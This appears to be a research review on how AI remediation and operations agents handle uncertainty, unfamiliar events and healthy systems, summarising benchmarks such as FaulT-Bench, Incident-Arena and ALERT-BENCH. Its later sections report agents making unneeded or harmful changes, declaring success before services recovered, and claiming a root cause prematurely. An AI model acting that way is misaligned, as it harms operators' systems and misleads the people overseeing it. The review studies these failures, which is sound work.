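The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right estimates the aleatoric part, because it averages the uncertainty within each model's predictions. Mutual information estimates the epistemic part. It measures how much, on average, learning which model is right would reduce the total uncertainty, and it is zero when all the models agree.

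| Predicted chance of a fault | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models give 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Half give 95%, half give 5% | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| All give 99%, for an event unlike their training data | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

In the first row, every model has learned that such alerts are equally likely to go either way. In the second, the average is also 50%, but each model predicts either 95% or 5%. H(0.95) and H(0.05) are both 0.29 bits, so the remaining 0.71 of the total 1 bit comes from disagreement between the models. An agent that kept only the average would treat these two alerts alike, although more evidence could probably settle the second.

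The third row is the dangerous case for a novel benign event, because both kinds of uncertainty are small and the agent gets no warning that its diagnosis may be wrong.

### A fault detector with three verdicts

Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*, built the split into a fault detector. Each network in their ensemble learns from healthy data and predicts both a sensor's reading and the variance of the noise around it. The average of the predicted variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the predicted readings estimates epistemic uncertainty. The detector then gives one of three verdicts:

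- **Out of range**, if epistemic uncertainty exceeds a limit that about 99% of the training data stay below.
- **Fault detected**, if the models agree but the actual reading is far from their forecast.
- **No conclusion**, if the models agree and the reading is close to the forecast.

Suppose three such models forecast the load on the billing database, each estimating noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. On an ordinary night they forecast 39%, 40% and 41%. The variance between these forecasts is 0.67. Adding the noise variance of 25 gives 25.67, whose square root is about 5.1 points. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector multiplies this by 2.576, which sets the alarm threshold at about 13 points from the forecast. If the database were noisier, the threshold would widen automatically.

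On the last night of the quarter, the models forecast loads of 30%, 50% and 70%. The variance between them is now 267, so the verdict is "out of range" whatever the actual load is. That is a good result for the first quarterly billing run, because it keeps the agent from calling the load a fault without a sound basis.

The third verdict protects the later diagnosis. Mohammadi and colleagues combine several detectors to narrow down a list of possible faults. A false alarm can remove the real cause from that list, whereas a missing alarm removes nothing.

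However, the models in this example can disagree about the last night of the quarter only if the date is among their inputs. If they receive just the hour and the day of the week, the inputs for that night are identical to those for any other Tuesday night. The models all forecast a load of about 40%, and the detector reports a load of 95% as a fault.

### Why models can be confidently wrong together

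Li, Lu and colleagues (2025, a different group from the Gandalf researchers) explain how such shared confidence arises in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A model trained only to tell cats from dogs can be sure that an airplane is a dog if the airplane has the features that separate dogs from cats, because the model never had to learn what makes an airplane different from both. An agent trained only to tell disk faults from memory faults could be just as sure that a billing run is one of them.

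Their tests show that this is common. The researchers set a limit on uncertainty that 95% of familiar images stayed below. Across 14 image models, an average of more than 60% of unfamiliar images also stayed below it. A language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another did worse, since over 92% of the examples from each of two other datasets passed as familiar.

The opposite error also occurs. Familiar photographs that contain several objects produce high uncertainty because more than one label is correct. Similarly, the agent is unsure about the noisy latency spike even though it has seen hundreds like it.

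More training data of the familiar kind can make unfamiliar events harder to detect. As the data accumulate, the models that fit them become more alike, so they disagree less about everything, including inputs unlike any in the training set. In one of the tests, a method that estimates epistemic uncertainty became worse at spotting unfamiliar images as its training set grew. Another ten years of ordinary nights could likewise make an ensemble more confident about the first billing run, even though those nights included no billing runs.

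### Measuring distance from past data

Novelty detection addresses the problem more directly by checking whether the current data resemble anything in the past. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which Weiß and colleagues used as one of their three drift tests:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the set of current readings, μ is their past average, and Σ records how much each metric varies and how the metrics vary together. For two metrics with correlation ρ, whose current readings lie a and b standard deviations from their averages, the formula becomes:

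D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the number of customer requests and the database's load normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9.

| | Requests (a) | Load (b) | Distance (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A busy sale | +2 | +2 | 2.1 |
| High load with few customers | −2 | +2 | 8.9 |

Each reading is two standard deviations from its average, so checking either metric alone would make the two situations look equally unusual. The distance is four times as large in the second situation because load rarely rises while requests fall.

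*ClouDens* (2026) applies the same measure to the telemetry of a large cloud system. It scores several subsets of the metrics separately and combines the results. The combination its authors consider the best balance raised about two alerts a day and 153 false positives over the whole test. Adding subsets caught more anomalies but raised more alerts. Counts of server and client errors were especially useful for detecting obviously abnormal behaviour.

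The result also depends on what the detector measures. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance, calculated from the network's internal features, separated the dogs from the familiar images barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.54. Training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats. On a larger set of images, choosing the most useful features in advance raised the AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but features that helped detect one kind of unfamiliar image made others harder to detect. Similarly, an agent that measures only requests and load cannot detect that all the requests come from a new network.

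### Why distance does not show harm

The first billing run would produce high load with few customers, and so would a faulty query that never finishes. Both could lie at exactly the same distance from past data. Bayes' theorem shows what is missing:

odds of a fault = [P(readings | fault) / P(readings | benign)] × [P(fault) / P(benign)]

To judge harm, the agent needs to know how often faults produce such readings compared with legitimate activity, including legitimate activity that has never happened before and so doesn't appear in past telemetry. Li and colleagues similarly argue that novelty depends on how likely the data are under some other process as well as under the familiar one.

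Giving the model a separate category for novel benign events may not help with events unlike the category's training examples. The researchers tested such a category on a network that learned to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra category, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A model that learned the category from product launches might therefore recognize another launch and still mistake a billing run for a fault.

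Distance from the training data is more useful as a veto. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes systems that first check whether an input is too far from the training data, then how uncertain the classifier is. Either check can stop the system from answering. A remediation agent with this kind of veto would withhold the diagnosis "storage fault, 99%" without declaring the event harmless.

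### When missing knowledge looks like randomness

Even the first row of the ensemble table, where every model gives 50%, is ambiguous. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case in which the models agree on 50% because they all lack the same fact.

In one version of this case, a company has moved its database to a new storage system that is equally likely to be able or unable to handle the billing run. If it can, the chance of a fault is 10%; if it can't, the chance is 90%. All the training data come from ordinary nights, when it makes no difference whether the system can handle billing. The best prediction for billing night is therefore a 50% chance of a fault, and well-trained models will all converge on it.

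The ensemble's disagreement is then zero, so the decomposition classifies the whole bit as aleatoric. But someone who knew whether the storage could cope would have only H(0.9) = 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the other 0.53 bits are missing knowledge.

Young trained eight small networks on an abstract problem with these probabilities. The networks' measured disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, while the true figure stayed at 0.53 bits. A calibration check would not reveal the error, because a fault does follow in half of such cases.

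Disagreement can also be too high. Networks start training from random values. Young shows that, in a simple linear case, doubling the spread of those values quadruples the variance of the ensemble's predictions, even though the models have learned just as much. Disagreement therefore depends partly on how engineers trained the models, and an agent should not treat it as a direct measure of missing knowledge.

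Data from more ordinary nights would never resolve the doubt about the new storage, but a realistic load test could. Young therefore divides uncertainty into three kinds:

| Kind | Example | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | The 0.47 bits that remain once the storage's limits are known | Nothing, within this model |
| Epistemic, reducible with more of the same data | A service has had only three latency spikes | More spikes |
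| Epistemic, reducible only with different data | Nobody has tested the new storage under the billing load | A load test |

A remediation agent needs the last distinction because it may usually respond to doubt by collecting more telemetry. If the missing fact doesn't affect that telemetry, the agent can watch for hours and learn nothing about the fact.

### Criticisms of the distinction

**Whether uncertainty counts as missing knowledge or randomness depends on the model and its inputs.** In *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) point out that someone who knew a coin's exact physical state could predict a toss better than chance, even though a coin toss is the usual example of randomness. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the practical point that more examples reduce epistemic uncertainty, while measuring something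 extra about each example can reduce uncertainty that had seemed aleatoric. The form of the model matters too, because a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve will leave large errors however much data engineers collect. Researchers disagree about whether to call those errors aleatoric, because this type of model can never remove them, or epistemic, because a better type could.

Definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. Kirchhof and colleagues consider a learner that has narrowed the possible explanations to two, one that makes a fault certain and one that makes it impossible. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between explanations, but close to its minimum if it means the number of explanations still open. Both definitions could help an agent in this position, because it knows little about whether the alert is a real fault but may need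 only one good test to find out.

The estimates are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a study in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates from a wide range of methods had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. When the correlation is that high, both estimates rank alerts in nearly the same order, so an agent gains little from having both.

**A single language model has no ensemble.** A deployed language model is usually one checkpoint, or saved set of weights. Lin and colleagues explain that the decomposition then sets mutual information to zero and treats all the uncertainty as aleatoric, even when the model lacks a fact. Asking the same model ten times does not fix this, because five answers of "fault" and five of "harmless" would show its overall uncertainty but not the cause.

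Researchers use substitutes, such as ensembles that vary only a small set of added weights, or small classifiers that read the model's internal state. In *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025) estimate epistemic uncertainty from three internal signals, which indicate whether the model relies on the document it received, understands it, and is answering honestly. The method needs a few labelled examples to find the signals, and then only three short calculations per answer. It ranked unreliable answers better than existing methods on several question-answering tests that supplied the relevant document. The method does not look for missing documents, which may be a more serious problem for a remediation agent, for example when nobody gave it the ticket about the new customer.

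**Agents can change what they know.** Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the division into epistemic uncertainty (missing knowledge) and aleatoric uncertainty (randomness) suits a fixed question with fixed inputs, but not an agent that can search for documents or ask people. If an agent asks the database team whether an index rebuild is running, its uncertainty is epistemic while an answer may still come. If nobody replies and the agent has to decide, the uncertainty becomes aleatoric for practical purposes, until the agent thinks of someone else to ask. On this view, the label depends on which uncertainties someone intends to reduce, not on the alert itself.

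*Position* recommends that agents state which possibilities remain, why they cannot choose between them, and what would help them decide. It accepts that numbers work better when another program has to act on them, and that the two terms remain useful shorthand if writers define them.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also argues that two categories are too few. It starts from the decision to be made and measures uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. Suppose an alert has a 50% chance of being a fault, but the machine is an unused spare that the agent can restart without disrupting anything. The entropy is 1 bit, but if a restart would fix the fault, the expected loss is zero and there is no reason to investigate further. If the alert came from the orders database instead, the expected loss could be very large at the same 50% chance.

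### What the distinction is still good for

The main reply to these criticisms is that different kinds of doubt call for different actions. Lin and colleagues recommend asking a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, and searching or handing over to someone else when the model lacks a fact. If a monitoring tool returns unreliable readings, the agent can repeat the query or check another source. An agent cannot tell which of these to try from a single confidence score of 50%.

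Researchers disagree on how to apply these labels. Lin and colleagues class an ambiguous request as aleatoric, while Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say it makes little sense to call uncertainty irreducible and then reduce it by asking for clarification. The latter group proposes calling uncertainty epistemic if any test available to the agent could reduce it. This definition suits remediation because it ties the label to the agent's tools and permissions. Uncertainty about the same alert may be epistemic for an agent that can read the change calendar but aleatoric for one that cannot.

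The latency spike shows how much this can matter. From telemetry alone, the chance of a storage fault is 50% and will stay there. But the other half of the spikes came from index rebuilds, which the database team is supposed to log. Suppose the agent finds a matching change record for 80% of rebuilds, and that 2% of storage faults happen to coincide with such a record. Then:

P(fault | matching record) = (0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 2%

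P(fault | no record) = (0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.20) ≈ 83%

One record raises the agent's confidence that a rebuild caused the spike from about 50% to near certainty. The agent could not have become this certain by watching the latency, however long it watched. It should still apply the effect and duration tests to the rebuild.

The agent can estimate the value of the search before making it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use the expected information gain, which is the entropy before a test minus the average entropy afterwards. The agent will find a record 41% of the time, leaving 0.17 bits, and find none 59% of the time, leaving 0.66 bits:

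expected gain = 1 − (0.41 × 0.17 + 0.59 × 0.66) ≈ 0.54 bits

If the search finds no record, asking the database team is a sensible next step, provided that the answer is worth the delay.

*Towards Generalizable Context-Aware Anomaly Detection* (Zou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test with 1,252 cases, each containing about seven and a half minutes of metrics and logs. In 16 of its 44 scenarios, the metrics look alarming but the logs contain a harmless explanation. The paper also presents a system in which one language-model agent watches the metrics and a second reads the logs only when the first reports an anomaly. A third combines the findings, and fixed rules then check whether the metrics and logs both fit the proposed fault. If no explanation passes after several attempts, the system abstains.

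Its F1 was up to nearly 20% higher than that of the comparison methods. Some of those methods also received the logs, so the improvement comes at least partly from how the system uses them. A language model generated the cases, and the reason for a strange metric may be less clear in real logs.

The agent has no past cases of the unfamiliar traffic from which to calculate an expected gain, but it can still choose a test for which the explanations predict different results. A new customer should have a recent contract or support ticket, a program stuck in a loop should send nearly identical requests, and an attacker may be trying many passwords. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* recommends that agents report such tests separately from observed facts and inferences. It counts a test that distinguishes two explanations as progress even if the agent never finds the root cause.

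## How language-model agents behave when nothing is broken

Good records can help an agent explain a strange alert, but the agent must also be able to conclude that nothing needs repair. Most tests of remediation agents don't require that conclusion, because researchers usually break a working system, send the agent an alert, and check whether it finds or repairs the fault.

### Why tests full of faults miss over-diagnosis

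A diagnostic agent has two error rates: how often it misses a real fault, and how often it names a fault in a healthy system. A test in which every system is faulty measures only the first. Suppose two agents each find 95% of real faults, but one names a fault in 5% of healthy systems and the other in 60%. Both would score 95% on such a test. If each then handled 100 alerts, 10 of them from real faults, the results would be very different:

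| | Real faults found | Healthy systems blamed | Share of diagnoses that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 9.5 | 4.5 | 32% |
| Second agent | 9.5 | 54 | 85% |

A program that answered "fault" every time, without looking at any data, would get a perfect score for detection.

In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) compare their benchmark with 12 others for operations agents. They list only one of the 12, ORCA-bench, as fully including cases where the correct response is to change nothing. ORCA-bench has 195 of these no-fault controls and 884 incidents, but it uses recorded telemetry, so its agents cannot change anything.

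AIOpsLab, a 2025 benchmark with 48 problems, includes two with no fault, one in each of its two demonstration applications, a hotel-booking site and a social network. Only one of the four language-model agents tested, a plain GPT-4 with a command line, recognized both systems as normal. The other three mistook normal activity, such as the benchmark's own simulated traffic, for a fault. They included Flash, the only agent with a perfect score on the main detection task. Two cases are too few to give a rate, and these agents are now several generations old, but Flash's results show that an agent can score perfectly on detection and still raise false alarms.

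Incident-Arena has no tasks in which nothing is broken. Each of its 20 tasks puts one or more faults into a live business application, such as an online shop or a workplace chat service. Hidden checks then test whether the repair restored the service, lasted, and stayed within the permitted changes. The best configuration passed 64.3% of its trials. Before accepting a task, Fu and colleagues confirm that doing nothing fails it. This is a sensible check that the fault is real, but it excludes every task in which doing nothing is correct. An agent could therefore score 64.3% and still diagnose faults in every healthy system it was given.

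### FaulT-Bench

*FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) tested over-diagnosis directly. It emulated eight computer networks of 4 to 32 devices, each device running real networking software in its own container. Each network had 25 scenarios, 9 of which had no fault. In every scenario, the agent received a help-desk ticket and an outline of the network, then investigated with 22 tools.

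| What the ticket does | Network | Scenarios | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes a real fault accurately | Faulty | 80 | 0.932 |
| Reports a fault that does not exist | Healthy | 72 | 0.820 |
| Blames the wrong device | Faulty | 24 | 0.957 |
| Gives the wrong cause | Faulty | 24 | 0.911 |

One of the false tickets reports that an office's gateway, which connects the office to the rest of the network, drops out at random for a few seconds at a time. The gateway is actually stable, and a test from one of the office's computers loses no data. The researchers checked in advance that each healthy network behaved as intended, and they documented deliberate restrictions, such as blocked traffic between offices, so that nobody would count them as faults.

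Three agents each attempted all 200 scenarios three times, for 1,800 runs in total. SADE ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with written playbooks for different families of fault. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, ran on the same model without the playbooks. ReAct, which ran on GPT-5, is a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool. Another language model then scored the diagnoses, with 70% of the score for accuracy and 30% for the explanation.

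Misleading tickets did little damage when a real fault existed. A stopped program or missing route leaves evidence, and the agents usually found it wherever the ticket pointed. The lowest scores came from the healthy networks:

| Agent | Over-diagnosis, as a share of answered runs | Runs with no answer | Correct "no fault" verdicts, out of 216 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SADE | 24% (51 of 210) | 6 | 159 |
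| ReAct | 16% (33 of 209) | 7 | 176 |
| Claude Code | 11% (21 of 198) | 18 | 177 |

Claude Code reported fewer false faults than ReAct, but it also used up its 20 turns without an answer more often. The two agents therefore correctly judged the network healthy almost equally often, as shown in the last column, which follows from the other two.

SADE and Claude Code use the same model, so SADE's playbooks and helper scripts probably explain most of the difference between them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the playbooks, which are meant to help find real faults, also give the agent more things to blame when the network is healthy.

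The rates of 24%, 16% and 11% describe three particular agents and may not hold for current ones. Newer models have since appeared, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which Fu and colleagues tested.

### How the wording of a ticket changes the diagnosis

The researchers also rewrote each of the 72 false tickets in five ways, without changing the networks, and ran every agent twice on each version. In the table, "detail" means names and addresses that the agent can check, such as a device name or an IP address.

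| Version of the ticket | Over-diagnosis | Runs with no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original: technical, suspects a cause | 17% | 5% |
| Non-technical, asserts a definite cause | 16% | 9% |
| The same, but only suggests the cause | 35% | 19% |
| The same, with all detail removed | 47% | 22% |
| Non-technical, apologetic, gives no cause | 31% | 11% |
| The same, in a confident tone | 28% | 13% |

A confident tone from the user hardly mattered and, if anything, helped slightly. Work on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user, would predict the opposite. Tseng and colleagues explain that an agent can refute a definite claim by testing it, which it can't do with a vague complaint. For example, an agent told that "the router port is failing" can check the port, but "something keeps cutting out" could refer to almost any part of the network.

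Changing the definite cause to a suggested one raised over-diagnosis from 16% to 35%, although both versions contained the same number of names and addresses. Removing the detail then raised it to 47%, a smaller increase. A specific claim to test therefore seems to matter at least as much as a specific device to look at.

Claude Code's results depended most on how the ticket was worded. On tickets with no detail, it failed to answer in 49% of runs and named a fault in 74% of the runs it did answer. It correctly reported no fault in about 13% of all these runs (0.51 × 0.26), compared with about 61% for SADE and 51% for ReAct.

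An alert from monitoring software usually names a machine, a metric and a time, so it resembles the detailed tickets more than the vague ones. The 47% figure is more relevant to an agent that takes requests from chat, where someone might write only that the site feels slow.

The gateway ticket also shows a weakness in the scoring. It describes an intermittent problem, which a clean test lasting a few seconds cannot rule out. If a gateway failed for three seconds every hour, nearly every short test would also be clean. The benchmark's verdict is correct because the researchers know they injected no fault, but an agent on a real network would have better grounds for reporting that it could not reproduce the problem than for declaring the network healthy.

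### Why the agents keep looking

The investigation logs show how over-diagnosis happens. The agents usually tested for the reported symptom and correctly found it absent. They then kept probing until they found a real but harmless condition somewhere in the network, and presented it as the root cause. For instance, an agent might confirm that the gateway is stable, notice a deliberate block on traffic between two offices, and recommend removing the block.

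The researchers think the agents lack a criterion for concluding, with evidence, that no fault exists. Careless reasoning doesn't seem to explain the over-diagnosis. SADE over-diagnosed the most on the original tickets, yet its reasoning on the healthy networks scored 0.933 out of 1, the highest of the three agents, and its individual observations were mostly accurate.

When a network has a real fault, the agent finds it, reports it and stops. A healthy network has no such stopping point, and each extra check is another chance to find something odd. Claude Code averaged 13 checks for accurate fault tickets and 30 for healthy networks with no detail in the ticket. Suppose, as an invented figure, that each check has a 2% chance of revealing a harmless oddity that the agent would accept as a cause. The chance of finding at least one is then about 23% after 13 checks (1 − 0.98¹³) and about 45%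 after 30.

These searches are also expensive. Across all 3,960 runs in both experiments, the 9% that ended without an answer accounted for 23% of the cost. In *Causely*, Claude Code without the company's product spent an average of 348 seconds on each question about the healthy cluster, compared with about 92 seconds when there was a real fault.

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues gave coding agents 200 bug reports about problems that had already been fixed. The correct response was to leave the code alone, but five recent models made undesirable changes in 35% to 65% of cases. The researchers call this an action bias, and training may contribute to it. The agents held back only when the instructions explicitly presented inaction as a way to succeed. A remediation agent's instructions could likewise list "no repair needed" as a valid result,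 although this study tested software maintenance, not live operations.

Making agents stop at the first plausible answer would be the wrong solution. In the 2026 conference talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Alex Palcuie, an engineer who helps keep Anthropic's Claude models running, gives an example. On New Year's Eve, one of the models began returning errors, and Palcuie asked Claude to investigate. Claude soon found that requests with exactly 22 images triggered a bug in the image-processing code. It then found that about 200 accounts were sending such requests. They belonged to a group of roughly 4,000 accounts, created at about nine a minute, most of which had never sent a request. Claude concluded that the underlying problem was fraud. Palcuie admits that a human engineer in his position would have reported a bug and stopped there.

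The New Year's Eve search started from real errors and followed links in the data from those errors to the requests and then to the accounts. In the healthy networks, the agents had already found that the reported symptom was absent, so nothing connected the next oddity they found to the complaint. Before naming a cause, an agent could check whether the reported symptom is present and whether the condition it has found would produce it.

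### From a wrong diagnosis to an unneeded change

The agents in FaulT-Bench could only propose repairs, so its results do not show how often a false diagnosis leads to a harmful action. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) let agents act during long runs in which faults occurred. Two of its agents carried out 69 and 68 actions, of which 46% and 47%, respectively, went to services with no active fault. Some of these may have been late responses to faults that had already ended, and the benchmark does not measure the damage they did. It also matches actions to faults only by service, so a useless restart of a faulty service counts as correctly targeted.

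Another agent in *SRE-Marathon* took only 5 actions in three runs. It made few unneeded changes, but it also repaired almost nothing. A low number of mistaken repairs is therefore informative only if the same test also counts successful repairs.

Agents also make unnecessary changes after a successful repair. In Incident-Arena, agents applied every action in the reference solution in 1,638 trials, but only 59% of them passed. Among the trials with enough data to compare, 70% passed when the agent made no further changes, and 53% passed when it did. In 145 trials, the agent moved a maintenance window to another unsafe time. In 38, it set a limit on database connections correctly and then raised it too far.

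This comparison does not prove that the extra changes caused the failures, since harder tasks may need more changes. The opposite mistake was also common. In 340 trials, the agent had applied the whole solution but declared success before the service recovered. Sometimes a queue of delayed work was still draining, and the agent only needed to wait. More often, the fault had left damage that still needed repair, such as duplicate records. The agent has to tell whether a system needs more time or more work. Across the tasks as a whole, more reasoning helped little. Among the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest.

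### When agents dismiss too much

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, found that language-model agents investigating security alerts mostly erred by missing real attacks rather than by over-diagnosing. Their benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded logs that include a multi-stage attack. An agent receives one alert, searches the logs, and either dismisses the alert or escalates it to a human analyst. Of the 1,247 alerts, 1,022 were benign.

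The researchers compared five ways of organizing an agent, all using GPT-4.1, an older model. Every version dismissed at least 40.4% of the alerts from the attack. False alarms were much rarer. All five versions correctly dismissed 879 of the benign alerts, and the published scores imply that the simplest version wrongly escalated about one benign alert.

The contrast with the network tests probably has several causes. The models and tasks differ. A help-desk ticket is a request to fix something, whereas a security agent chooses between two normal outcomes, one of which is dismissing the alert. This fits Gloaguen and colleagues' finding that agents hold back when inaction counts as success. The benign alerts were also very ordinary. Three detection rules produced 96% of them, mostly by matching successful email logins, generic warnings and the start of encrypted connections. The low false-alarm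 rate therefore shows little about how the agents would treat legitimate activity they had never encountered.

Many of the missed attacks followed searches that found nothing. The ReAct version dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, but 30.3% when at least one did. The agents apparently treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong.

Agents made more wrong decisions when asked to review their own work. One version corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones. Its false alarms rose from 8 to 65, and it made most of its reversals without retrieving any new records. Another version corrected 25 wrong decisions but reversed 132 correct ones, mostly by dismissing attacks it had been about to escalate. Reviewing the same evidence again can apparently push an agent towards either false alarms or missed attacks.

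Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, which separates these roles:

1. The Strategist gathers evidence and commits to a verdict.
2. The Adversary sees the evidence and the verdict but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or gaps.
3. The Judge decides, or asks for more evidence.

In one case, the Strategist reported 95% confidence that seven logins to one email account within three minutes were an attack. The Adversary pointed out that every login had succeeded and had come from the same internal address, and that an email program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert as benign. In the main test, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time dismissing an alert that the Strategist would have escalated, and all 31 alerts were benign.

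AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts and wrongly escalated about 12 of the 1,022 benign ones. In a test with 300 alerts, letting the Adversary make the final decision increased false alarms from one to nine. That test was too small to show whether the Adversary itself helped.

AIDA also has a rule, which the network agents lacked, for when it may conclude that nothing is wrong. The Judge can dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless explanation or if the search was complete enough to justify closing the case. AIDA averaged 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. A remediation agent could use a similar rule, but it would also need a strict standard for naming a fault, because an unneeded repair can take down a service, whereas a false escalation takes up some of an analyst's time.

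### Mistaking an effect for a cause

Palcuie also describes a recurring mistake that begins with a real fault. When Claude answers a prompt, its servers cache intermediate results to avoid repeating the same calculations for every new word. If the servers lose this cache, they must process many prompts again. On Palcuie's charts, the number of requests roughly doubles just as errors appear, and later both fall together.

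Each time Palcuie showed Claude such a chart, Claude concluded that demand had risen and the company needed more servers. The lost cache had caused the extra requests. Palcuie corrected this mistake six or seven times. Adding an explanation to Claude's standing instructions fixed this case, but Palcuie expects the model to keep confusing correlation with cause in the many situations the instructions do not cover.

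The model mistook the result of a fault for ordinary growth in demand, which is almost the reverse of over-diagnosis. An agent that has learned to tolerate traffic surges, perhaps after several product launches, could make this mistake more often. An agent can check for it by measuring traffic at a point the suspected fault cannot affect. If customers are sending no more prompts than usual but the servers are processing twice as many, the extra work started inside the system.

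Palcuie also warns that Claude tends to claim it has found the root cause when it has found perhaps three possible ones. He recommends trying a rollback, if it is easy, and checking whether the errors fall. On a healthy service, however, a fall in errors, like any cleared alert, doesn't prove that the rollback fixed anything, because a harmless disturbance may end by itself just afterward. This is one engineer's experience, and he doesn't report how often the model was right.

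### Why a false ticket differs from an unfamiliar event

In FaulT-Bench's healthy networks, the telemetry was normal and the ticket was wrong, which security teams would call a false positive. A novel benign event such as the first quarterly billing run instead produces a benign positive, because the database really is at 95% load and the alert is accurate.

| | Healthy network with a false ticket | First billing run |
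|---|---|---|
| Is the reported symptom present? | No | Yes |
| Is the telemetry unusual? | No | Yes |
| What would settle the question? | Testing the symptom | Finding out who started the job, and whether it is harming customers |

An agent could therefore learn to handle every false ticket correctly and still fail on the billing run. The rule "stop if the reported symptom is absent" would remove much of the over-diagnosis in these tests, but it would not help when the symptom is present but harmless.

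Over-diagnosis might be more common with real unfamiliar events, since they give the agent something conspicuous to blame. It might also be less common, because an unusual load often has a cause the agent can find, such as an entry in the job scheduler. Even then, the agent could correctly identify a billing run as the cause and wrongly recommend stopping it. A test would detect this error only if it scored the cause and the recommended action separately.

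The other benchmarks do not test this either. AIOpsLab's two no-fault cases contain only ordinary simulated traffic. The agents in ALERT-BENCH had no access to change records or lists of approved maintenance, which Tsegai and colleagues suggest adding. The test by Zou and colleagues comes closer because some of its scenarios pair alarming metrics with a harmless explanation, but its agents had no running system to repair.

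A direct test would run an unfamiliar but legitimate job on a live system, alongside a fault that produces nearly the same telemetry. The agent would have access to tickets and a change calendar, and would be free to act. It would pass only if it repaired the fault and left the job alone.

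## Whether agents notice and learn from the limits of their experience

Some engineers want agents to answer every alert before a person does. *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (Tane, 2026) proposes that an agent close false alarms with its reasoning attached, repair what it can, and page an engineer only for something "genuinely novel". Tane, who is building a company on the idea, also wants many more alerts, because investigating one is almost no burden once nobody has to wake up for it. An alert could then fire when the slowest requests become 3% slower.

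Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, replied the next day. Hochstein expects agents to handle many incidents well under this arrangement, but worries about the one they can't. An agent needs to be complex to cope with many kinds of trouble, but that complexity makes its behaviour hard to predict. Hochstein predicts an incident in which agents try a repair and make things worse, and people join only afterwards. Those people then have to understand the original fault and everything the agents have done to it, possibly while the agents are still acting. Hochstein supports this forecast with aircraft accidents involving automatic controls and unexpected agent behaviour in security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

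The disagreement turns on what an agent does with a case outside its experience. In Tane's design, the agent pages an engineer if it can't fix the problem. But an agent that mistakes the first quarterly billing run for a runaway query does have a fix available, which is to kill the query, so it never reaches that step. Tane's proposal therefore depends on the first of three abilities:

1. noticing that a case is unfamiliar
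2. saying so to someone who can help
3. doing better next time

Tane suggests that teams start with their noisiest alert, let an agent investigate it for two weeks, and count how often an engineer finds something the agent missed. This is an easy way to measure how well the agent handles routine work. However, the noisiest alert is also one of the most familiar, so a perfect score would be little evidence of how the agent would handle the first billing run.

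### Asking an agent how sure it is

Disagreement between several models can signal missing knowledge, but a deployed agent usually runs on one model. An alternative is to ask the agent how confident it is. Lin and colleagues tested this in August 2026 by having agents state, after each step of a task, the probability that they would eventually succeed. Two agents answered 300 questions by looking up documents, with at most six steps per question. Two others did chores in a simulated household, with at most 50 steps.

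The researchers compared these statements with a baseline that used only the step number. For example, if 40% of runs that reach step 20 succeed, the baseline gives about 40% at step 20 in every run, regardless of what has happened in that run. In the table, AUC shows how well the estimates rank successful runs above failed ones (0.5 is chance). The gap is the average stated probability minus the actual success rate, in percentage points.

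| Model and task | AUC of stated confidence | AUC of step number | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 0.59 | 0.56 | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | Above the baseline | 0.50 | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | 0.53 | 0.76 | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | 0.29 | 0.77 | +30.1 | +83.2 |

Stated confidence did not consistently rank runs better than the step number did. It ranked Gemini's runs better, but in the household it was much worse for both models. Llama's confidence was higher in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. The small difference in the first row could be due to chance.

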